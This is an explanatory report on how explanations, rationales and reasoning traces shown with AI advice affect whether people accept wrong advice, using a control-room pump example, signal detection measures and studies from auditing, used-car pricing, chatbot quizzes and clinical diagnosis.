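# Explanations, visible reasoning and the acceptance of wrong AI advice

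## AI advice, explanations and the four ways a decision can go

An AI decision aid gives advice (an answer, a diagnosis or a recommended action) to a person who makes the final decision. Doctors, programmers and plant operators use such aids. Many aids display an explanation next to the advice, meaning anything that is supposed to convey why the system gave it. Designers have long expected explanations to make the aids safer, because a person who sees the reasons should be able to notice bad ones. Researchers were already studying explanations in the expert systems of the 1990s, which applied rules taken from human specialists. Many experiments since then have found that people accept advice more readily when it comes with reasons, whether the advice is right or wrong.

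Suppose an operator in a chemical plant's control room sees that flow through a cooling-water pump has been dropping for ten minutes and that the pump casing is vibrating. A language model connected to the plant's sensors displays a diagnosis that the strainer on the pump's inlet has clogged, with advice to switch to the standby pump and clean the strainer. The operator can accept or reject this advice, but doesn't know whether it is right.

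| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right:** the strainer has clogged | The standby pump takes over and cooling recovers | The operator hunts for some other fault while the flow keeps falling |
| **Advice is wrong:** a valve upstream has half closed and starves both pumps | The crew swaps pumps, the standby starves too, and the process overheats | The operator keeps looking and may find the valve |

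The correct acceptance rate is the share of right advice that people accept, and the wrong acceptance rate is the share of wrong advice that they accept. A high wrong acceptance rate is called overreliance. Neither rate means much without the other. An operator who accepts all advice has a perfect correct acceptance rate, but will eventually swap pumps when the actual problem is a half-closed valve. Rejecting all advice avoids such mistakes but makes the aid useless. For the aid to be useful, people must accept right advice more often than wrong advice. Psychologists measure this difference as discrimination (d'), separately from a person's general readiness to say yes (the criterion, c).

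These outcomes describe what people do, which can differ from how they feel about the system. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) follows earlier research in treating overreliance as a behaviour and trust as an attitude that only partly drives it. Someone short of time, for example, may follow a system they don't much trust. A supplier may offer a survey of user trust as evidence of safety, but the survey cannot show which cell of the table users' decisions fall into. The paper also counts the opposite failure, underreliance, as harmful, since people who have watched a machine err may later ignore it when it is right.

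### Kinds of explanation, and what makes one faithful

Suppose the true fault is the half-closed valve, so the diagnosis on the screen is wrong. Any of the following displays could still accompany that diagnosis.

| Kind | What it is | A line of it |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted features | The inputs that weighed most in the prediction | "Main inputs: inlet pressure (falling), vibration (rising), flow (falling)." |
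| Similar cases | Past cases that resemble the present one, with their outcomes | "Closest match: pump A, 14 March, clogged strainer." |
| Rationale | Text that a language model writes to justify an answer, usually after producing the answer | "The strainer has probably clogged, because inlet pressure fell before the flow did." |
| Reasoning trace (chain of thought) | Intermediate text that a reasoning model generates before its answer | "A worn impeller would leave inlet pressure steady. It fell, so the restriction is upstream. The strainer is overdue for cleaning..." |
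| Reasoning summary | A shortened version of the trace, which is what many commercial products display | "Ruled out impeller wear; traced the fault to the inlet strainer." |

The sensor readings in these lines may all be accurate, but the operator can't use them to tell a clogged strainer from a half-closed valve, because both faults lower the pressure at the pump's inlet. To tell them apart, the operator has to go and check the pressure drop across the strainer.

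An explanation is faithful when it reflects what led the model to its answer. Suppose the previous shift left a note in the log, "strainer again?", and the model would have named the strainer because of that note, whatever the sensors showed. A rationale that cites inlet pressure but omits the note is unfaithful, even if every fact in it is correct. Reasoning traces come before the answer, but experiments have shown that they too can omit what determined it.

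An explanation can be faithful even when the advice is wrong, because it can accurately describe how the model reached a wrong answer. Such explanations are valuable to the operator. Most operators who learned that the diagnosis rested on a colleague's guess would want to check it again. An unfaithful explanation can also help if it happens to point to a fact that the operator can check. Whether an explanation is faithful and whether it helps people catch errors are therefore separate questions.

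### Automation bias, and an old doubt about explanations

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid's output instead of checking for oneself. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. People who had it made errors of omission, missing events that it failed to flag, and errors of commission, following its recommendations when their training and other, fully valid instruments contradicted them. People without the computer did better on the monitoring task.

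In the control room, an omission would be failing to notice an overheating bearing because the assistant displays nothing and the operator has stopped scanning the gauges. A commission would be swapping the pumps because of the assistant's wrong diagnosis. Even an explanation that works perfectly could prevent only the commission, because in the omission there is no advice to explain.

If wrong AI advice tends to rest on visibly bad reasons, showing those reasons gives the operator a chance to reject it that a bare answer would not. This works only if the flaw appears in the explanation and the operator is able and willing to recognise it there. Otherwise, the explanation can still make the advice seem more authoritative, and so make the operator more likely to accept it.

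In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) had practising auditors work with a simulated expert system that could explain its conclusions in different ways. Explanations made the auditors more accepting of the system's advice. The most effective kind was a justification, which gave the grounds for a conclusion rather than the steps taken to reach it. Ye and Johnson treated greater acceptance as the goal, which made sense when the worry was that professionals would ignore sound advice. But a rise in acceptance alone does not show whether people have become better at telling sound advice from unsound.

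In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) asked students to decide whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier, with the help of an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless the experimenters had told them why it might err. That explanation increased both trust and reliance, even when the aid did not deserve it. It seems to have made the errors easier to excuse, though one might expect a warning about a machine's weak points to make people more careful.

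### How often people follow wrong advice from a chatbot

Two recent sets of experiments show how large the underlying problem is with language models. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions invite a quick but wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The answer that comes to mind is that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Some participants could consult a version of ChatGPT built into the survey. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer on some randomly chosen problems and the tempting wrong answer on the others, each with a short rationale.

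In the first study, run in a laboratory with 359 people, participants who could use the chatbot opened it on slightly more than half of the problems. When they did, they followed right advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. These two acceptance rates, defined above, differ by only 13 points. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the problems. People with it solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when its answer was wrong, so wrong advice left them worse off than no advice. People with the chatbot were nevertheless more confident, averaging 77.0 against 65.3 on a scale of 100, although about half of its answers were wrong.

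The 79.8% figure covers only the trials on which a participant chose to ask the AI, and people who ask are presumably less sure of their own answer. Across all trials on which the AI was set to give a wrong answer, whether or not the participant asked, the share that ended in acceptance works out at roughly 42%. Still, an educated adult can check these problems with a line of arithmetic, and most people who received a wrong answer accepted it.

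With a 30-second limit per problem, people who had consulted the chatbot followed wrong advice about as often as people with unlimited time (72.3% against 74.6%), but fewer of those who rejected it reached the right answer themselves. Across all three of Shaw and Nave's studies, people who had received wrong advice followed it on 73.2% of trials, overrode it and answered correctly on 19.7%, and overrode it but still answered wrongly on 7.1%. Under time pressure, they overrode it and answered correctly on 6.2%, and overrode it but answered wrongly on 13.8%. An operator who rejects a wrong diagnosis under time pressure may therefore still fail to find the real fault.

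Paying people for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback after each answer reduced the wrong acceptance rate from 80.0% to 57.7% and raised the correct acceptance rate from 87.6% to 92.2%. They became more selective about which advice they accepted, rather than just more suspicious of all of it. The design does not separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, and operators seldom learn within seconds whether a diagnosis was right.

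Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied withholding judgment, an option that the four outcomes leave out. An operator can often do this by stopping, putting the plant in a safe state and calling somebody. In five experiments with 3,132 participants in total, the researchers asked people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the vehicle a character drives, and always let them decline to answer. They chose questions that the language model they used would almost always get wrong.

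In one of the experiments, people working alone declined 44% of the questions, and people who could ask the model declined 3%. Across the conditions with no money at stake, people answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without the model and 9.2% with it. Some participants must therefore have given up an answer they had, or could have reached, for a wrong suggestion, so the model did not merely fill gaps in people's knowledge. In the study that measured confidence, the average was 29.6 out of 100 without the model and 75.9 with it. Almost all of the advice was wrong, but one stored suggestion gave a cartoon turtle's colour as green, which the answer key accepts. If anything, a correct suggestion like this makes the measured loss of accuracy too small.

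Small rewards and penalties led people to ask for advice less often and to answer more accurately, but people with the model still declined to answer far less often than people without it. The effect also appeared when people did not have to ask for advice. When Marcoccia and colleagues displayed it automatically, participants declined 1% of questions, compared with 35% for people working alone with nothing at stake. This setup is closer than advice on request to a control-room assistant that displays its diagnosis unprompted.

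Both papers are preprints. They show that people follow wrong advice from language models at high rates, but neither isolates the effect of explanations, so it remains unclear whether explanations raise or lower those rates. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, every answer came with a rationale, so there was no comparison group that saw only the answer. Marcoccia and colleagues did not vary the explanation either, though some of their suggestions included invented supporting details. In one case, participants were told that a pirate ship's figurehead was a crocodile and that this suited the film's Egyptian setting. The design cannot show whether such details helped persuade participants. According to an IBM Think article based on an interview with Capraro, the study also did not test safeguards such as source links or competing answers.

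### What the EU AI Act asks for

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, also reflects the hope that people will catch errors if they can interpret an output. *Article 13*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the makers of systems classed as high-risk to make them "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. Deployers are the organisations that use a system. The article requires an appropriate type and degree of transparency, but does not specify whether a rationale, a list of highlighted features or something else would satisfy it.

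*Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the maker to supply the system so that the people who oversee it can interpret its output correctly and can disregard, override or reverse it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on it ("automation bias"). That clause applies in particular to systems that, like the pump assistant, give information or recommendations for human decisions.

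Awareness of automation bias is a weak requirement, because an operator can know all about the bias and still have no way to tell a clogged strainer from a half-closed valve. Article 14 also sets no limit on how often operators may accept wrong advice. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* makes the related criticism that the Act concentrates on the makers of AI systems and does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias.

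None of this applies yet. The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including AI used in critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety legislation, such as machinery and medical devices, the duties now apply from 2 August 2028.

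The amendment also affects which assistants count as high-risk. For some systems, the classification depends on whether the AI is a "safety component". The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which explain the aims of the new rules, tie that status to the maker's declared purpose for the system and exclude systems intended solely for functions such as user assistance or performance optimisation. The maker of a fault-diagnosis assistant might therefore argue that its product only assists the user and is exempt from the duties for high-risk systems, even if control-room operators follow nearly everything it recommends.

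## How to measure whether an explanation informs or only persuades

Suppose the supplier of the pump assistant adds a rationale to every diagnosis and reports that operators now follow the advice more often and make more correct decisions. Both claims can be true even if the operators are no better at noticing a wrong diagnosis. When most diagnoses are right, anything that makes operators agree more often will increase the number of correct decisions. To find out whether the rationale helps operators catch errors, the supplier needs to measure how often they accept correct diagnoses and how often they accept wrong ones.

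Call the correct acceptance rate H and the wrong acceptance rate F. The letters stand for "hit" and "false alarm" in signal detection theory, a statistical model of how observers tell a signal from noise. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply the model to people who receive AI advice. Accepting right advice counts as a hit and accepting wrong advice as a false alarm. The model assumes that each piece of advice gives the operator an impression of how sound it is, and that right advice makes a better impression on average. The impressions form two bell curves of equal width, one for right advice and one for wrong, and the operator accepts whatever passes a certain threshold. Discrimination (d') and the criterion (c) then follow from the two rates:

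d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a rate into a point on a standard bell curve. That share of the curve lies below the point, which is measured in standard deviations from the average. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. d' is the distance between the averages of the two curves, and it is zero for someone who accepts right and wrong advice equally often. c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. It is negative if the person leans toward accepting advice and positive if they lean toward rejecting it.

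An explanation informs if it raises d'. It merely persuades if it raises H and F together but leaves d' unchanged, which lowers c. In Shaw and Nave's chatbot experiment, payments and feedback raised d' from about 0.31 to about 1.22, calculated from the acceptance rates given earlier. This was a large gain in discrimination, but it did not come from an explanation.

The formulas don't work for rates of 0% or 100%, where z is infinite. Someone who sees only four pieces of wrong advice can easily accept all of them. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of trials, which turns four out of four into 90%. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses this correction in a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones.

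It also helps to check what a paper counts as a hit. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. A hit in their study is correctly saying that a theme is present, whatever the AI advised. Compared with no assistance, a bare recommendation lowered c by 0.19 and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34, while neither d' nor overall accuracy differed significantly between the groups. Participants who received recommendations therefore needed less evidence to say a theme was present. This shift in how they judged is not the same as a greater readiness to accept wrong advice.

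### A worked example with used cars

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people in Germany and Austria who had bought or appraised used cars to judge whether the asking price in a listing was reasonable or too high. Participants saw the photographs, specifications and price, along with a verdict from the language model GPT-5.1. Three automotive experts determined the correct answers. The researchers chose the listings so that the AI's verdict was right in exactly 75% of cases.

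The researchers had queried the model three times for each car: once with the photographs, once with the specifications, and once with both to get an overall verdict. Each participant saw one of four displays. The first showed only the overall verdict. The second also showed the separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications. The third showed the overall verdict with a short written explanation, and the fourth showed all three verdicts, each with its own explanation.

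| Display | H | F | d' | c | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 67.8% | 56.2% | 0.31 | −0.31 | 61.8% |
| With separate verdicts | 72.1% | 63.8% | 0.23 | −0.47 | 63.1% |
| With an explanation | 71.8% | 60.0% | 0.32 | −0.42 | 63.9% |
| With separate verdicts and explanations | 77.4% | 64.6% | 0.38 | −0.56 | 66.9% |

Mishra and colleagues do not report d' or c. I calculated the values in the table from their published results, along with H and F in the two middle rows.

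People who saw more of the system's workings accepted more of its advice, both right and wrong. From the simplest display to the most detailed, H rose by 9.6 points and F by 8.4. Discrimination rose only slightly, from 0.31 to 0.38, while the criterion fell from −0.31 to −0.56.

The small rise in d' could easily be chance. If one treats every judgment as independent, the 95% interval for the change runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.3. The interval is wide because each person saw only four listings with wrong advice, and the study can't rule out a useful gain in discrimination. The rise in F is uncertain too. Across the four displays, the researchers found a clear difference in how people handled right advice but no detectable difference in how they handled wrong advice. The evidence for harm is firmer when they pool the displays with and without explanations. In the pooled data, adding the separate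 verdicts cut the share of wrong advice that people overrode from 41.9% to 35.8%.

That effect came from the listings where the two separate verdicts agreed. Showing both verdicts on those listings raised H from 70.8% to 80.0% and F from 62.5% to 75.0%. Agreement gave no reason to trust the AI more, since it was right 75% of the time whether or not its verdicts agreed. Both verdicts also came from the same model, so they could share the same mistake. When the verdicts disagreed, showing the conflict changed almost nothing.

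Mishra and colleagues have their own test for this pattern, the displacement slope. They plot each display as a point, with H on the horizontal axis and the share of wrong advice that people override (1 − F) on the vertical. A display that improved discrimination would lie above and to the right of the plain one. The richest display lies 9.6 points to the right but 8.4 points lower, a slope of −0.88. This is close to the −1 that would result if people had simply become more likely to accept advice, by the same number of points whether it was right or wrong. Along a line of constant accuracy, the slope would have been −3, because right advice was three times as common as wrong advice.

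A slope of −1 only approximates a constant d'. With d' fixed at 0.31 and the observed fall in c, the slope would have been about −1.1, so the two tests agree well enough here. They disagree when H is already near 100%. If H rises from 90% to 95% while F rises from 70% to 75%, the slope is −1, but d' increases from about 0.76 to 0.97, because on a bell curve a five-point rise takes a larger shift near 100% than near 70%. Whether that increase counts as better discrimination depends on how well the bell curves describe real operators, so it is safer to publish H and F alongside any summary of them.

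### Why more correct decisions can mislead

The researchers preregistered a prediction that explanations would increase "appropriate reliance", which they measured as the share of correct final decisions. The data supported it (p = .025). A supplier could quote that result accurately and still leave the buyer believing that explanations help people catch the AI's mistakes, an interpretation Mishra and colleagues warn against.

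Write p for the share of advice that is right. When there are only two possible answers, overriding wrong advice always gives the correct one, so

accuracy = pH + (1 − p)(1 − F)

If p is 0.75, a one-point rise in H raises the score three times as much as a one-point rise in F lowers it. Someone who accepted every verdict without looking at the car would score 75%, higher than the average under any of the four displays, even though their d' would be zero.

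Accuracy also treats the two kinds of error as equally bad, which they rarely are in a control room. Let R be the cost of rejecting right advice and W the cost of accepting wrong advice. The expected cost of errors per piece of advice is then p(1 − H)R + (1 − p)FW. If a new display raises H by ΔH and F by ΔF, it saves pΔH × R and adds (1 − p)ΔF × W. It does net harm when

W / R > pΔH / ((1 − p)ΔF)

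The right-hand side is the break-even cost ratio. The report author also calculated the following figures, using the changes that Mishra and colleagues observed between the plainest and the richest display.

| Share of advice that is right | Extra right advice accepted, per 1,000 pieces | Extra wrong advice accepted, per 1,000 pieces | Break-even cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 72 | 21 | about 3.4 |
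| 95% | 91 | 4 | about 22 |

If the aid is right 75% of the time, accepting a wrong answer has to be about 3.4 times as bad as rejecting a right one before the richer display does more harm than good. At 95%, it has to be about 22 times as bad, because there is so little wrong advice to accept. A display that only persuades is therefore easier to defend when the aid is very reliable. For a shopper judging car prices, neither error is likely to be 22 times as bad as the other. In the pump example, the ratio could be far higher than 22, because rejecting a right diagnosis might lead to an hour of searching, while accepting a wrong one might overheat the process.

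These ratios are rough. The observed 8.4-point rise in F is compatible with a true rise of anywhere from about zero to 17 points, and at 17 points the break-even ratios would fall to about 1.7 and 11. The second row also makes the doubtful assumption that operators would respond to an assistant that is right 95% of the time as these participants did to one that was right 75% of the time. And a pump has more than two possible faults, so rejecting a wrong diagnosis may not lead to the right one. R and W should therefore reflect what happens after the decision, including errors that a rejection only delays.

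### What other measures leave out

Many studies report measures other than H and F. The table shows how the change from the plainest to the richest display would have looked on some of the common ones.

| Measure | Definition | Change in the used-car study |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Share of all advice that people accept | 64.9% to 74.1% |
| False trust | Share of accepted advice that is wrong | About 22% for both |
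| Switch fraction | Where a person first disagreed with the advice, how often they switched to it | Needs a first judgment |
| Relative AI reliance | Where the first judgment was wrong and the advice right, how often they switched | Needs a first judgment |
| Relative self-reliance | Where the first judgment was right and the advice wrong, how often they kept their own answer | Needs a first judgment |

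The agreement rate counts agreement with right and wrong advice together, a weakness it shares with Ye and Johnson's study of auditors. A questionnaire about trust is an even less direct measure of people's decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on an AI system followed its recommendations more often, but their answers accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed them.

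False trust looks like the measure that a safety engineer would want, because it concerns the advice that operators will act on. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, defined it for a study of displayed reasoning. In terms of the two rates, it is

false trust = (1 − p)F / (pH + (1 − p)F)

False trust stayed at about 22% in the used-car study, even though people accepted about 15% more wrong verdicts with the richest display, because they also accepted about 15% more right ones. False trust also depends heavily on p. With the H and F measured for the richest display, it would be 45% if half the advice were right and 4% if 95% were. Palod and colleagues kept the AI right exactly half the time partly because false trust becomes rare when an aid is almost always right. A supplier that quotes a low figure may therefore have shown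 only that its model is accurate. False trust should also be reported with H, because a user who rejects nearly everything can score very low on it.

The other three measures in the table take into account what the person thought before seeing the advice. An operator who had already blamed the strainer and then reads the same diagnosis from the assistant has accepted the advice, but it didn't change the operator's answer. The switch fraction leaves out such cases. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses it because a decision doesn't clearly show reliance if the person already agreed with the advice. But like the agreement rate, the switch fraction alone doesn't distinguish accepting right advice from accepting wrong advice.

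*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) divides appropriate reliance into two rates. Relative AI reliance is how often people correct a wrong judgment after receiving right advice, and relative self-reliance is how often they keep a correct judgment after receiving wrong advice. An explanation that only persuades would raise the first rate and lower the second. Together, these rates come closest to measuring the effect of the advice itself. However, they require everyone to judge the case alone first, which may change how they treat the advice and doesn't match the use of an assistant that displays its diagnosis unprompted.

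The choice of cases can even reverse the conclusion about whether people lean toward accepting or rejecting advice. Berger and colleagues also count only initial disagreements. Across their ten datasets, people who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Those rates give a c of about 0.6, a strong lean toward rejecting advice. Adding back the cases in which person and AI agreed from the start, and assuming that nobody then changed their mind, gives rates of roughly 82% and 55% and a c of about −0.5, a lean toward accepting advice. Values of c from different studies are therefore hard to compare without knowing which cases each study included.

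Researchers also use "appropriate reliance" to mean different things. Mishra and colleagues use it for accuracy. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, cites a definition closer to d', based on people's ability to tell correct from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Labels for a single decision vary too. When a person drops a wrong answer for the AI's right one, some researchers call it appropriate reliance and others call it "beneficial over-reliance", according to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024).

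### Comparison with the best possible decision-maker

All of these measures judge a decision by how it turned out. Suppose the assistant is right in nine out of ten disagreements with an operator, and the operator can't tell which one it gets wrong. A sensible operator follows the assistant every time, but accepting the wrong advice still counts as overreliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that the usual definition leads to contradictions for this reason. When a team does worse than the AI would have done alone, its human members would seem to rely on the AI too little. Yet researchers who tally the errors in such experiments often find that most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, which counts as relying on the AI too much.

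Guo and colleagues compare people with an ideal decision-maker, which sees the case, the person's own first answer and the AI's recommendation, and always picks the answer with the higher expected payoff. Its score is the benchmark. The baseline is the score of the better of two fixed policies, always following the AI or always keeping the person's first answer. The gap between baseline and benchmark is the most anyone could gain by choosing case by case.

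They then divide a real person's shortfall into two parts by adding a second ideal decision-maker, who accepts the AI's answer exactly as often as the real person did but chooses the best cases in which to accept it. The difference in payoff between the two ideals is reliance loss, which comes from accepting too much or too little advice overall. The difference between the second ideal and the real person is discrimination loss, which comes from accepting advice in the wrong cases. The two losses correspond loosely to a badly placed c and a low d', but they are measured in payoff, so a small departure from the best overall rate of acceptance counts for little if it barely lowers the payoff.

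Guo and colleagues applied this to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI help. Participants accepted the AI's answers more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, which fits the original suggestion that explanations had led them to over-rely on the AI. But correcting the overall rate would have gained them very little, because nearly all of the loss came from accepting the advice on the wrong questions. Explanations did not significantly reduce this loss. Participants needed a way to tell which answers to doubt more than they needed a warning to trust the AI less.

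Guo and colleagues also point out that an explanation computed from the case and the advice gives an ideal decision-maker no new information, because that person already has both. Real people overlook things, so an explanation can still help by pointing out what they missed. A language model's rationale might also add general knowledge that the reader lacks, such as which other faults would produce the same readings.

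The benchmark is hard to calculate when every case is different, as with documents or plant faults. An ideal decision-maker fitted to the recorded outcomes would then seem to know the right answer to each case in advance, so the benchmark comes out too high. Guo and colleagues therefore also compute a lower bound by grouping similar cases. The method also needs each person's unaided answers and an agreed payoff for every outcome, whereas H and F need only a record of which advice was right and whether people accepted it.

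## What experiments found when classifiers explained their predictions

Researchers designed most of the experiments on explained advice before chatbots became common. The AI systems were usually classifiers, programs that sort a case into one of a few categories, and the explanations were mostly highlighted inputs. In several of the experiments below, the researchers made up the advice to control when it was wrong. The results therefore depend less on the technology of the time than one might expect, because they show how people respond to explanations. But participants in 2019 or 2020 had seen far less AI than people have now, and may have been more sceptical or more easily impressed.

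### An AI no more accurate than the people it advised

In early experiments, people who saw an AI's prediction with an explanation made more accurate decisions than people working alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) reviewed eight such results in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* and found that in all of them the AI alone would have been more accurate than the person and AI together. The table compares three of these results with one of their own experiments. The last column shows how much accuracy would have changed if people had accepted every prediction.

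| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with the explained AI | Change if they had accepted everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% | +12.4 points |
| Guessing income brackets | 65% | 75% | 73% | +2 points |
| Predicting the nutritional content of food | 46% | 75% | 74% | +1 point |
| Judging beer reviews (Bansal and colleagues) | 82% | 84% | 88% | −4 points |

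People were barely better than chance at spotting fake hotel reviews. Anyone who copied the AI every time would have scored 12 points higher than the average participant. An explanation could therefore have raised accuracy just by making people follow the AI more often, without helping them spot its errors. Because people were so poor at the task, they also had little chance of catching the few errors the AI made.

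Bansal and colleagues therefore picked tasks and test items on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers, and about 100 completed each version of each task. In two of the tasks, participants decided whether reviews were mostly positive or negative, with beer reviews in one and book reviews in the other. In the third, they answered logical reasoning questions, each with four possible answers, from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test.

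The AI was RoBERTa, an early language model that the researchers trained for these tasks. It classified 84% of the 50 reviews in each set correctly and answered 65% of the 20 LSAT questions correctly. In pilot tests, people working alone scored 87% on the beer reviews, 85% on the book reviews and 67% on the LSAT questions. Participants learned after each review whether they had judged it correctly, and they earned a bonus for scoring above 90%, which they could not reach by copying the AI.

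Everyone who had the AI's help saw its prediction and its confidence as a percentage. Some saw only these, while others also saw highlights on the words that counted most toward the predicted answer, or toward both possible answers in two colours. An adaptive display highlighted one side when the AI was confident and both sides when it was not. The highlights came from LIME, which estimates how much each word contributed to a prediction, except in one version of the adaptive display, where a researcher chose the most convincing phrases by hand.

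No automatic method could produce reasonable explanations for the LSAT answers, so the researchers prepared arguments of one or two sentences to show participants. They condensed the arguments for correct answers from a test-preparation book and wrote the arguments for wrong answers themselves, in the same tone. These arguments come closest, of all the explanations in the experiment, to the rationales that language models now write.

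With the confidence figure alone, people judged 89% of the beer reviews correctly, more than either the AI or people working without it. They judged 88% correctly when they also saw highlights for the predicted answer. No type of explanation significantly improved accuracy over the confidence figure on any task.

These flat averages combined two opposing effects. On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, people who saw an explanation of the predicted answer were more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, compared with people who saw only its confidence. Because a review has only two possible verdicts, the explanations must have made people accept the AI's answer more often both when it was right and when it was wrong. The LSAT result is less direct evidence of this, because those questions have four possible answers and a person could reject the AI's wrong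 answer but choose another wrong one.

When the AI was wrong about a book review, by contrast, people who saw its prediction explained were about 5% more accurate than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see the AI's mistakes on these reviews for themselves, so participants learned to discount it. In written comments, 30% of participants who judged book reviews reported mostly ignoring the AI, compared with 23% for beer reviews and 11% for the LSAT questions.

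These results on wrong advice come from many people but few items. The AI was wrong about only eight reviews in each set and seven LSAT questions, and everyone doing a task saw the same ones, so a couple of unusual reviews could account for much of a difference in the results. Bansal and colleagues tested overall accuracy for statistical significance but describe the split between right and wrong advice without such a test.

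The results for the adaptive display suggest why raising doubts doesn't automatically help. The display showed both sides for 25 of the 50 reviews in each set, including seven of the eight that the AI got wrong. People agreed less often with these uncertain predictions, but overall accuracy did not rise significantly. The AI was right about the other 18, so the display also gave people reasons to reject correct advice. The hand-picked phrases did no better than the automatic highlights, although more participants found them useful (53% against 38% for the beer reviews). In the comments that the researchers analysed, 138 participants mentioned using the explanations, but only 17 mentioned using them to check the AI's reasoning.

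### Clinicians given wrong advice

Crowd workers have little training in judging beer reviews and lose little if they are wrong. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) gave 220 clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, short descriptions of patients with depression and asked which antidepressant they would choose. Five specialists had rated each drug for each patient, giving 1 to the best choices, 0.5 to fair ones and 0 to the worst.

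Each clinician judged five cases without a recommendation and twelve with one, and four of the twelve recommendations were wrong. The researchers invented the recommendations and labelled each one as coming from a different model, so that a bad recommendation would not affect how the clinician judged the next. Some came with no explanation and some with a placebo, a sentence stating only that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnostic codes. Others came with four features of the patient's history or with relevant prescribing rules, such as preferring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia.

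| What the clinician saw | Average score, right advice | Average score, wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice without explanation | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Advice with placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Advice with patient features | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Advice with prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Clinicians scored an average of 0.357 without advice, 0.298 with wrong advice alone, and 0.262 when the wrong advice came with a list of patient features. The fall from 0.357 to 0.262 combines the effects of the advice and the explanation. The difference between the scores with and without the features is only 0.036, and the 95% intervals around those two scores (0.214 to 0.310 and 0.250 to 0.345) overlap so much that chance could easily explain it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that wrong advice made decisions worse and that these explanations did not prevent it, but only weak evidence that the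 explanations added to the harm.

The clinicians did not follow the advice especially often, even when it was right. They would have scored an average of 1 by following every right recommendation, but with right advice they scored only 0.384. Those who said they were not at all familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who said they were extremely familiar with it. Clinicians who reported more familiarity were also more confident and, on average, made slightly worse choices.

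Wrong advice did far more damage in *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), a study of chest X-ray diagnosis. It tested 138 radiologists and 127 internal and emergency medicine physicians, who have less specialised training in reading X-rays. Each participant saw eight cases with a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong in two. Of the radiologists, 27.5% misdiagnosed both of these cases, as did 41.7% of the other physicians. The suggestions came without explanations, so these are the errors that an explanation would have to prevent.

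Two years later, several of the same researchers added an explanation to the same X-rays. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave 223 physicians a suggested diagnosis, sometimes with arrows pointing to the area of the image it was based on. The arrows raised non-radiologists' diagnostic accuracy by 5.7 points (p = .042). Radiologists' accuracy rose by 3.4 points, which could have been chance (p = .120).

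All of the advice in this second experiment was right, and the researchers counted agreement with it as an accurate diagnosis. The experiment therefore showed a rise in the correct acceptance rate but did not measure the wrong acceptance rate. The researchers left out wrong advice on purpose, because a physician who caught an error in so short a series might have dismissed the adviser altogether. They also suspected, from their earlier results, that these participants would have missed wrong advice too. If the advice had been wrong, an arrow pointing at healthy lung might have exposed the error, or it might have persuaded the physician that something abnormal was there.

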